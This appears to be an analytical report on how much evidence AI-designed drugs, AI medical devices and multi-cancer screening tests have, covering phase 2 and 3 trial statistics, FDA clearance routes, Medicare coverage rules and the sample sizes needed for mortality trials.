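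Pamrevlumab had a longer and larger phase 2 trial, with 103 patients. The drug appeared to cut the loss of lung function by 60%, and the disease progressed in 10% of patients on the drug and 31% on placebo. But *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a review of treatments, reports that only 78 of the 103 finished the trial. The researchers had to estimate results for the rest, and in a small trial the method can change the result. In phase 3, with 356 patients, the loss was about 21% smaller on the drug, a difference that chance could easily explain.

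Zinpentraxin alfa's apparent benefit in phase 2 came from a handful of extreme readings. Researchers discovered this when they re-examined the data after a phase 3 trial of 664 patients showed no benefit. Two placebo patients had apparently been losing lung function at more than 2,000 millilitres a year, far faster than usual. In a placebo group of 40, one such patient would add about 50 millilitres a year to the average decline. Without the outliers, the drug and placebo groups declined at about the same rate. Rentosertib's high-dose and placebo groups had fewer than 20 patients each, so a single unusual reading could distort the result even more.

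*Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that nerandomilast's main phase 3 trial had 1,177 patients and that both doses slowed the decline in lung function. The FDA approved the drug in October 2025. Its 12-week phase 2 result had looked much like ziritaxestat's, so anyone comparing the two drugs at that point would have had little reason to expect one to do better than the other.

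Nerandomilast's benefit, 69 millilitres over a year, is almost the same as the 70 millilitres that pamrevlumab achieved in its failed trial. Pamrevlumab's trial was much smaller and its measurements varied more, so its result was uncertain, with a range from 60 millilitres worse than placebo to 190 better. The failed trial doesn't prove that pamrevlumab is useless. Pirfenidone, which doctors now prescribe around the world, also missed its goal in one of its first two large trials, according to *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

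The newest IPF results are better. *Efficacy and Safety of Inhaled Treprostinil in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) pooled two phase 3 trials in which inhaled treprostinil preserved lung function. In October 2026 the American drug company Bristol Myers Squibb announced phase 3 results for admilparant, which acts on the same chain of signals as ziritaxestat. Johnson (2026) reports in *ALOFT-IPF* that the 60-milligram dose met the trial's goal but the 120-milligram dose did not. This odd result could mean that side effects made patients stop taking the higher dose, or that chance helped the lower one. The company did not say how large either dose's effect was.

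### Why a positive phase 2 trial is often wrong

Part of the explanation is the same arithmetic that makes most positive results false when a test looks for a rare disease. Suppose 10% of the drugs entering phase 2 work. A trial's power, which corresponds to a test's sensitivity, is the chance that it gives a positive result when the drug works. The false-positive rate is the chance that a useless drug gets a positive result.

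Suppose 1,000 drugs are tested and 100 of them work. Trials with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would give positive results for 80 of the working drugs and 45 of the 900 useless ones, so 64% of the 125 positive results would be right. Small trials with only 30% power would detect 30 of the working drugs and still pass 45 useless ones, so only 40% of the positive results would be right.

| Drugs that really work | Positive results that are right, 80% power | Positive results that are right, 30% power |
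|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 40% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 94% | 86% |

Rentosertib's phase 2a trial belongs in the right-hand column at best. With 17 or 18 patients per group, it would detect a true benefit over placebo of 100 millilitres after 12 weeks only about a third of the time. That benefit would be larger than nerandomilast achieved in a year. Insilico designed the trial to check safety and choose a dose, not to detect such a benefit.

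Small trials also exaggerate benefits. In a trial of this size, the gap between two groups has to reach about 125 millilitres to be statistically significant. A drug with a smaller true effect can reach that gap only by chance, and its estimated benefit will then shrink in the next trial, as pamrevlumab's did.

The table also shows that AI could help most by finding better targets, which would raise the share of drugs that work. Faster design wouldn't change any of the percentages. If AI could double that share from 10% to 20%, a positive result from a good phase 2 trial would be right 80% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that it can, and rentosertib's target is the first real test in patients of whether Insilico's software can pick a better one.

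### What rentosertib's phase 3 trial can settle

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in its phase 3 trial had taken the drug. Respiratory Therapy describes a plan to randomise 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals to rentosertib or placebo for 52 weeks. The primary endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in FVC.

A full year of treatment fixes the main weakness of the earlier trial, but 320 patients is not many. If half of them take the drug and the readings are as consistent as in the nerandomilast trial, the new trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 90 millilitres. If the readings are as noisy as in the pamrevlumab trial, the benefit would have to be nearly 190 millilitres for the same chance. A drug as good as nerandomilast could therefore fail. But a difference as large as the 119 millilitres seen in phase 2 would probably show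 up if the hospitals measure carefully. Zuojun Xu, who leads both trials, has asked for consistent data across the centres.

If hospitals recruit as fast as those in the phase 2a trial did, the phase 3 trial would take about a year and a half to fill, and the last patient would finish in 2029. Insilico's software may have saved two years at the start, but testing rentosertib in IPF patients, which began in June 2023, would have taken about six years by then. A second phase 2a trial, planned for 60 patients in the United States, should help show whether the drug has the same effects outside China.

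FVC is a surrogate endpoint. Spagnolo and Maher cite an analysis of ten trials in which each 2.5% fall in FVC over three months was associated with a 15% higher risk of death. That link doesn't guarantee that a drug that preserves lung function will prolong life, just as a drop in late-stage cancers doesn't guarantee that screening will reduce deaths. The older drugs slow the decline in FVC without improving symptoms or quality of life.

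IPF researchers use FVC because they consider trials with deaths as the endpoint impractical. Some evidence suggests that FVC is a good surrogate. A sister trial tested nerandomilast in patients with other kinds of progressive lung scarring. According to *Evolving management of SARD-ILD*, the risk of death was about half as high on the higher dose as on placebo (hazard ratio 0.48, range 0.30 to 0.79). But the trial narrowly missed its most important secondary endpoint, a combination of sudden worsening, hospital stays and death, so the result for deaths alone doesn't count as proof.

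### Zasocitinib, the candidate closest to approval

Zasocitinib is a pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger, also American, and sold it to the Japanese drug company Takeda for $4 billion. Zasocitinib has reached FDA review, which rentosertib has not yet done. In September 2026, pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reported that the FDA had begun a priority review and would decide in mid-March 2027.

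The evidence includes a phase 3 trial comparing zasocitinib with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu, or one more person with clear skin for every four or five treated. Stein Gold led the trial and has an interest in how people see it, but the gap is too large for optimism to explain. Takeda's phase 3 trials together covered nearly 3,000 patients.

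Clear skin is also a better endpoint than FVC, because patients can see it and it is what they want from the drug. But people take psoriasis pills for years, and 16 weeks is too short to reveal a rare or slow harm. TYK2 belongs to a family of proteins called JAKs, and the FDA added warnings about heart attacks and cancer to several JAK-blocking drugs only after a trial that had followed patients for about four years. Drugs that block TYK2 alone may well avoid these problems, and longer follow-up will show whether they do.

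How much of this success is due to AI depends on what counts as AI. Schrödinger's software calculates from the laws of physics how strongly a proposed molecule will bind, so that chemists can make only the most promising ones. Machine learning played a smaller part. The software did not choose the target. Geneticists had found that people with certain variants of TYK2 are less likely to get psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown that blocking the protein at an unusual site, away from the part most similar to the other JAKs, could work.

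Zasocitinib's known target made success much more likely from the start, so the drug belongs near the bottom row of the table of positive results, and rentosertib belongs near the top. The head-to-head trial is still unusually good evidence for computed design. Both pills block the same protein, so the difference in results must come from the molecules and their doses. Stein Gold credits zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and its longer effect on an immune signal that the protein transmits. The simulations helped the designers achieve that selectivity.

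No regulator appears to have approved a drug with an AI-designed molecule by early December 2026. Insilico calls rentosertib's phase 3 trial the first in the world for a drug produced by generative AI, and if that is right, no such drug could have finished testing. The nearest case is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that chemists had designed without the software of the British company BenevolentAI. In early 2020 BenevolentAI used that software to identify baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The drug later reduced deaths in randomised trials, and the FDA approved that use in 2022.

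### Counting successes

Companies often support their claims with success rates. Insilico reports that all of its candidates advanced from nomination to the studies that regulators require before human trials. But the company itself decides whether a candidate advances at this step, and the rate is little evidence of how the drugs affect patients.

The best-known independent count is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), which covers trials up to the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 AI-derived drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. The uncertainty is large, especially in phase 2, where a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74% would fit the data. There was no phase 3 rate to report.

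A high pass rate in phase 1 is plausible, since software is good at predicting whether a molecule will dissolve, last in the blood and avoid harming the liver. The high rate may also come from which drugs were counted. The count includes older compounds for which AI found a new use, and doctors often already know that these are safe. It also leaves out trials that had not finished. Companies decide whether to call their drugs AI-derived, and they have little reason to do so after a drug fails.

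Whether a drug counts as a success can also depend on when it is judged, as with REC-994 from the American company Recursion. Recursion's software compared images of diseased and healthy cells to find existing compounds that made the diseased ones look normal. It picked one for cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of weak blood vessels in the brain can bleed. In September 2024 the company announced that a phase 2 trial with 62 patients had met its primary endpoint, which was safety. Brain scans after a year also showed signs that the clusters had shrunk in patients on the higher dose. In May 2025 Recursion dropped the drug because longer follow-up had not confirmed the improvement.

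A 2024 count could have listed REC-994 as a phase 2 success, and a count a year later would list it as a failure. Rentosertib's phase 2a trial also met a safety endpoint, so it counts as a success on the same basis. A fairer count would include every AI-derived drug from the day it entered phase 1 and record as successes only those that beat a placebo or an existing drug on a result patients would notice. By that standard, zasocitinib has passed, REC-994 has failed, and rentosertib's result is about three years away.

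## What regulators accept, and whether to require proof of fewer deaths

Before approving a new drug, the FDA normally expects randomised trials in which patients do better on it. The rules for tests and software are looser. The table shows the main ways these products reach American patients.

| Route | What the maker has to show the FDA | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-developed test | Nothing, if one laboratory designs and runs the test | Galleri since 2021 |
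| Clearance, known as 510(k) | The product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | Most AI that reads scans |
| De Novo classification | Safeguards can control the risks of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk product | Software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs (2018) |
| Premarket approval | Evidence gives reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective | ImageChecker in 1998, and Galleri's pending application |

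Of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the time, 1,195 (96%) had come through the clearance route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. To get clearance, the maker names an older product and shows that the new one has the same purpose and works about as well. For software that reads scans, this usually means an accuracy study on stored images.

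The FDA may have cleared the older product by comparing it with a still older one, so a program can reach hospitals after a long series of comparisons without anyone having tested whether patients benefit. Small losses of accuracy can also add up from one product to the next, as they can in repeated non-inferiority trials. ImageChecker, the first mammogram program, needed full approval in 1998. In 2020 the FDA moved programs of that type to a lower risk class, so newer ones need only clearance.

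Companies often advertise a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA, which does not by itself allow a product to be sold. The FDA gives it, on early evidence, to products that might improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening disease. The maker then gets quicker advice and a priority review. Galleri received the designation in 2018, according to GRAIL, more than seven years before the company applied for approval.

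The FDA reviews almost no laboratory-developed tests. The agency adopted a rule in 2024 to phase in oversight, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. Laboratories must still meet federal standards for reliable measurement, but those standards don't cover whether the result helps the patient. *Her Doctor Will Order a $949 Blood Test* (Terzo, 2026) describes a multi-cancer test that American doctors can already order and that Medicare patients must pay for themselves.

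Even full approval doesn't require proof that a test helps patients, since the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in deciding on Galleri. But three years earlier, its outside advisers on multi-cancer tests generally wanted randomised trials against usual screening, though they split on whether cancer deaths should be the primary endpoint (FDA, *24 Hour Summary*, 2023). They thought a shift to earlier-stage diagnosis could support a claim of "early" detection. The 2026 panel's request to drop the word "early" is in line with that advice, because NHS-Galleri found no reduction in late-stage cancers.

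### Three devices out of 1,357

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025. The list is incomplete because the agency compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. Mesko (2026) reports in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that none of the devices uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such products before sale and monitor them afterwards.

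In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every device listed by 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three devices (0.2%) had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Most of the studies (62%) were observational. If that percentage refers to the 34 trials, about 13 devices (1% of the total) had a trial in which researchers decided who got the device, and those trials may not all have been randomised.

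These figures probably understate the evidence. A search like this can miss trials registered under the name of a disease or hospital project instead of a product. Not every device needs a trial with patient outcomes, either. Software that sharpens an image or measures the volume of a heart mainly has to get the image or measurement right. The relevant devices, those meant to find disease or change treatment, are only part of the 1,357. But even if Lunde had missed nine out of ten studies of patient outcomes, the share would still be only about 2%.

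### Who decides whether healthy people should have a test

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a product, but the bodies that decide whether health services should offer it to people without symptoms ask for more evidence.

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on screening programmes. Its criteria, which grew out of the WHO list of 1968, call for high-quality randomised trials showing that the programme reduces deaths or illness. The committee also considers whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

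The US Preventive Services Task Force gives each service a letter grade. Most private insurers must pay in full for services graded A or B. A D means the task force recommends against the service, and an I means the evidence is insufficient. The task force also relies heavily on randomised trials, but it does not consider cost, and it is more willing to fill gaps in the evidence with computer models, for example to choose the ages at which screening should start and stop.

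The task force recommended CT lung screening for heavy smokers in 2013, two years after the first large trial, NLST. The British committee did so in 2022, after the Dutch and Belgian NELSON trial and several English pilots. Some British smokers probably died because of the delay, but by 2022 NELSON had shown how to avoid most of the false alarms that NLST produced.

### What Medicare may pay for from 2029

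Medicare generally cannot pay for a screening test unless Congress has authorised it or the task force has given it an A or B grade, so companies and patient groups campaigned for a law on multi-cancer tests. President Trump signed it on 3 February 2026 as part of a large spending package (Office of Rep. Terri Sewell, *On World Cancer Day, Rep. Sewell Celebrates Signing*, 2026). The benefit takes effect on 1 January 2029, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

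The terms appear in House Ways and Means Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 842* (2025) and in a summary of the final version, American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *The Nancy Gardner Sewell Medicare Multi-Cancer Early Detection Screening Coverage Act*:

- The FDA must have cleared or approved the test.
- The health secretary must find it "reasonable and necessary for the prevention or early detection of an illness" through Medicare's usual process for national coverage decisions.
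- Medicare will pay for one test every 11 months at most, at no more than its price for a DNA test of stool samples, which is about $600.
- In 2029 it will pay only for people who are at least 50 and have not turned 65 by 1 January. The upper limit then rises by one year each year.
- If the task force gives a test an A or a B, the limits on age and frequency no longer apply.

The law does not guarantee payment. Discoveries in Health Policy's *MCED Legislation Survives into Final Budget Bill* (2026) points out that Medicare may write a coverage decision but does not have to, and that it need not wait for the task force. The wording could also allow coverage of a test that detects cancer early without reducing deaths.

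The age limit excludes most people on Medicare. Americans usually join at 65, so in 2029 the benefit will reach those who turn 65 that year, plus some younger people with disabilities. The limit then rises by a year each year, so people born before 1964 will never qualify, and would have to pay for their own tests, unless the task force endorses one.

The limit also keeps the cost down. CBO's *H.R. 7148, Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), the official estimate for Congress, puts the cost at about $2.3 billion up to 2035. If 20 million people on Medicare had a $600 test every year, the tests alone would cost $12 billion a year.

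### The argument for waiting

The strict position is that nobody should offer a new screening test outside a trial until a randomised trial has shown that it reduces deaths. It depends on four premises:

1. Finding a disease earlier does not necessarily help the patient.
2. Most of the people a screening test can harm are healthy.
3. Only a randomised comparison of deaths can show whether the benefit is real.
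4. Waiting for that comparison does less damage than offering a test that may not work.

People who defend the strict position often leave the last premise unstated, and it is the hardest to defend.

### When earlier detection can be taken for granted

Chest X-rays, the urine test for neuroblastoma and the blood test for ovarian cancer all found cancers early without measurably reducing deaths, so early detection alone does not show that a test saves lives. This concern applies less to new products that only replace a test that already works.

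Webb and colleagues give the example of stool tests for bowel cancer screening. Randomised trials had shown that an older test for hidden blood reduced deaths from bowel cancer. Health services then replaced it with a newer one, the faecal immunochemical test, without a new mortality trial. They had good reason to, because more people took part when offered the newer test, and when the two tests flagged the same share of people, more of those flagged by the newer one had cancer or advanced adenomas.

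A mortality trial comparing the two tests would have been huge. If the older test cut bowel cancer deaths from 0.5% to 0.42% and the newer one cut them to 0.4%, detecting that difference would take about 1.6 million people in each group.

There is a similar case for exempting AI that reads mammograms when it finds cancers that radiologists would have found anyway. The case is weaker for the extra cancers it finds, because the old mammography trials don't show what happens to women with those cancers. There is almost no case for exempting Galleri, which mostly looks for cancers that have no proven screening test.

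### Harm to healthy people, and their right to choose

Doctors usually demand stronger evidence before offering something to healthy people than before treating the sick, because healthy people have more to lose. A patient with advanced cancer may have little to lose by trying an unproven drug, but most people who take a screening test have no cancer, so the test can harm them and can benefit them only by reassuring them.

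One reply is that the harm from a blood sample is tiny and adults may spend their own money as they like. Waiting also harms people who feel healthy but have an undetected cancer. In FDA's *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2023), a transcript of the panel meeting, an agency official said that about 70% of new cancers in the US are of kinds with no standard screening test, and that screening finds only 14% of all new cancers. AJMC's *Bipartisan Support Secures MCED Coverage in Medicare* (2026) welcomed the new law because it will speed up access to the tests.

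The 14% shows how much room there is for a better test, but not that any particular test is better. The argument from choice is stronger, and is a fair reason not to ban private sales to people who understand what they are buying. However, private sales also affect other patients, because people flagged by the test need scans and clinic appointments that other patients need too. Buyers also can't weigh the benefit against the harm if nobody has measured the benefit. Choice is a much weaker reason for a public programme to invite millions of people who haven't asked for the test.

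### Whether only randomised deaths will do

Some screening has been shown to work without a randomised trial. Deaths from cervical cancer fell much faster in Iceland and Finland, which had national smear programmes, than in Norway, which had none at the time. Japan's experience after it stopped testing babies for neuroblastoma was also informative, although it was not a randomised trial.

Such comparisons work when the effect is very large, or when a whole country starts or stops at once. The likely effect of a multi-cancer blood test is a few per cent, much smaller than the usual difference between people who choose screening and people who don't. In the European prostate trial, that kind of comparison roughly doubled the apparent benefit. The 2023 panel did not believe that data from ordinary practice could show whether a multi-cancer test reduces cancer deaths.

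A more serious objection is that mortality trials often miss real benefits. In simulations by Sasieni and colleagues, an effective test produced a significant fall in advanced cancers 76% of the time, but in deaths only 37% of the time. A rule requiring a significant fall in deaths in trials of the usual size would reject most effective tests.

This is a good argument against small trials, but a weaker one for using late-stage cancers alone as the endpoint, since some tests that do not work would also pass. Its strength depends on whether anyone can run large enough trials.

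### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the share who would die without screening (p₁) and the share who would die with it (p₂):

People per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventions that a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it exists and should use a 5% significance test. The part in square brackets measures how much the numbers of deaths vary by chance. The table applies the formula, with invented death rates, to one test for a single cancer and one for many cancers.

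| Deaths counted | Without screening | With screening | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cancer | 0.5% | 0.4% | 70,000 |
| One cancer, if half of those invited stay away | 0.5% | 0.45% | 300,000 |
| Any cause, same test as in the first row | 10% | 9.9% | 1.4 million |
| All cancers, multi-cancer test | 5% | 4.5% | 28,000 |
| Any cause, same multi-cancer test | 15% | 14.5% | 79,000 |

Screening saves the same people in the first and third rows, one in every 1,000. The trial that counts all deaths needs 20 times as many participants because heart attacks, strokes and accidents produce far more random variation than one cancer does. If poor attendance halves the benefit, the trial has to be about four times as large.

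A multi-cancer test could need a smaller trial than a test for a single cancer, because cancers together cause so many deaths. But the figures in the table assume that the test prevents a tenth of cancer deaths during the trial. If it prevented a twentieth, the trial would need about 116,000 people per group, compared with 71,000 in NHS-Galleri. If follow-up were also shorter, so that only 2% of the control group died of cancer, it would need about 300,000 per group.

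### The dispute over deaths from all causes

In 2016 Vinay Prasad, Jeanne Lenzer and David Newman argued in the *BMJ* that doctors should not tell people that screening saves lives unless it reduces deaths from all causes. A count of cancer deaths can miss people who die from the treatment.

However, all-cause mortality detects harm as poorly as it detects benefit. In the trial in the first row of the table, which has 70,000 people per group, screening prevents about 70 deaths, but about 7,000 people in each group die during the trial. Chance alone could easily move the difference between the groups by 100 or 200 deaths. About one time in four, the screened group would have more deaths than the control group even though screening had prevented some.

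Requiring a significant fall in deaths from all causes would therefore block nearly every test for a single cancer, including CT scans for lung cancer if only one ordinary trial were available. It is better to look for hidden harm directly. In NLST, 16 people in the CT group and 10 in the X-ray group died within 60 days of an invasive diagnostic procedure. Six extra deaths is a small number compared with the CT group's 87 fewer deaths from lung cancer. Longer-term harm from treatment is harder to trace, so researchers should pool all-cause deaths from several trials.

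The critics have a stronger case on multi-cancer tests. According to the table, a trial that counts all deaths needs about 79,000 people per group, only slightly more than NHS-Galleri had. If a company expects its test to prevent a tenth of all cancer deaths, regulators can reasonably ask it to show that the test helps people live longer.

### The price of waiting

Webb and colleagues estimate that a screening trial takes 5 to 15 years. If the test works, some people will die during that time whom it could have saved. For example, if ten million people are eligible for a multi-cancer test that would prevent five deaths per 1,000 people over ten years, a ten-year delay would result in 50,000 preventable deaths.

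If the test does not work, ten years of annual tests at $600 each would cost $60 billion and, at a specificity of 99.5%, produce about half a million false alarms. A government that gave the test a one-in-four chance of working would expect to spend about $4.8 million for each death prevented. CT screening of heavy smokers prevented one lung cancer death for every 320 people who had three annual scans. At an assumed $300 a scan, that is under $300,000 per death prevented. While smokers are still missing their scans, the money would do more good if spent on scanning them than on an unproven test.

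The result of a mortality trial can apply to later versions of a product, because the trial shows whether finding a certain set of cancers at a certain point in their growth saves lives. If it does, the maker of a later version has to show only that it finds the same cancers at least as early, as with the newer stool test. A trial can therefore be useful even if the AI model it tested is obsolete before it ends. That is a common complaint about testing software, since AI programs change faster than laboratory tests, and even GRAIL changed Galleri between the English trial and its FDA application. Requiring one trial for each kind of screening is much less demanding than requiring one for each software update. Researchers can make later comparisons easier by storing every scan or blood sample.

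Selling a test first also makes it harder to evaluate later, as happened in the American prostate trial, where most of the control group had the PSA test anyway. Once Medicare pays for multi-cancer tests, it will be harder to find a control group that doesn't take them.

### Evidence in stages

Sasieni and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers check step by step whether counting late-stage cancers can substitute for counting deaths. For most steps, they suggest one threshold for continuing and another for stopping. Evidence that falls between the two is unclear.

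| Question | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Are early cancers less deadly than advanced ones? | Five-year death rates differ by at least 30 points, or by at least 10 points and twofold | They differ by less than 10 points and less than twofold |
| Do advanced cancers cause many of the deaths? | They cause at least half | They cause less than a quarter |
| Are the cancers the test detects unusually dangerous for their stage? | Their death rate is less than 1.2 times that of the cancers it misses | Detectable early cancers are as deadly as detectable advanced ones |
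| In a randomised trial, does screening reduce advanced cancers and predicted deaths? | One result is significant and the other points the same way | The data rule out a fall in advanced cancers |
| In a pilot programme, do patients survive as predicted? | The model still gives a worthwhile fall in deaths | Even the best case does not |

Predicted deaths are estimated from each patient's stage at diagnosis and whether the test detects the cancer. A second reason to stop at the fourth step is that the data rule out both the reduction the trial was designed to find and any fall in predicted deaths. If the trial succeeds and the economics look favourable, a pilot programme could start before the mortality results arrive.

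These checks would have flagged a problem with liver cancer at the start. Sasieni and colleagues assume death rates for advanced and early disease that differ by 10 percentage points, but the higher rate is far less than double the lower, so liver cancer fails the first test for continuing. NHS-Galleri fails the fourth, because late-stage cancers were 3% higher in the tested group. It does not clearly meet the rule for stopping either, since the data are still consistent with a reduction of up to 8% and nobody has published the trial's predicted deaths. By the team's own criteria, the trial does not yet justify a pilot. Sasieni and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and do not intend them to bind regulators.

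The pilot is the scheme's weak point, because governments find it hard to withdraw a test from people who believe it protects them. Japan tested babies nationwide for nearly two decades before it stopped. A pilot should therefore start with a published date for the mortality analysis and a fixed rule for ending the programme.

Webb and colleagues also suggest using an early endpoint to abandon failing tests. If screening does not reduce late-stage cancers, it is unlikely to reduce deaths, and the trial can stop. This would save years on many useless tests, but for slow-growing cancers it could end the trial of a test that works. In the British trial of a single PSA test, the invited men had as many high-grade cancers as the control group, but a small reduction in deaths appeared after 15 years.

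### Randomising the roll-out

A country that has decided to introduce a test can still learn whether it works by introducing it region by region in random order. In this stepped-wedge design, which Webb and colleagues mention, the regions still waiting serve as the control group. Nobody waits longer than the roll-out would have taken anyway. The design suits cancers that kill quickly but is poorly suited to prostate cancer, because the last region would start long before any difference in deaths appeared.

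England's AgeX trial randomised more than four million women in the national breast screening programme to be invited or not for extra mammograms just below or just above the usual age range. The programme already held the women's addresses and mammography records, and national registers record their deaths. A trial with 1.4 million people in each group is therefore possible where one organisation sends the invitations and can link them to death records.

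Medicare has payment records for most Americans over 65, though it does not run a screening programme. It has sometimes paid for a new treatment only if patients joined a trial or a registry, an arrangement called coverage with evidence development. In 2012, for example, it agreed to pay for heart valves inserted through a blood vessel if hospitals reported the results to a national registry.

The 2023 panel recommended a registry for multi-cancer tests. The registry could record false alarms, biopsies and delays in diagnosis, but without a control group it could not show whether the tests reduced deaths. Medicare could find out by offering the first tests by lottery among the people who become eligible in 2029, and using its own records to follow those who were offered a test and those who were not.

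The age limit in the new law accidentally creates a rougher version of that experiment. People born in the last weeks of 1963 will never qualify under it, while those born in the first weeks of 1964 will, and the two groups should otherwise be almost identical. Suppose 4% of them would die of cancer within ten years, half of those eligible take the test, and it cuts cancer deaths among those who take it by a tenth. Researchers would then need about 150,000 people in each group. About four million Americans turn 65 each year, so two weeks of birthdays on each side of the cutoff would be enough. If only a fifth took the test and it cut their cancer deaths by a twentieth, researchers would need nearly a year of birthdays on each side, and the difference in age would start to matter. The comparison would also be weaker if too many people born before the cutoff bought the test themselves, and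 it would end if the task force gave the test an A or B grade, which would make everyone eligible.
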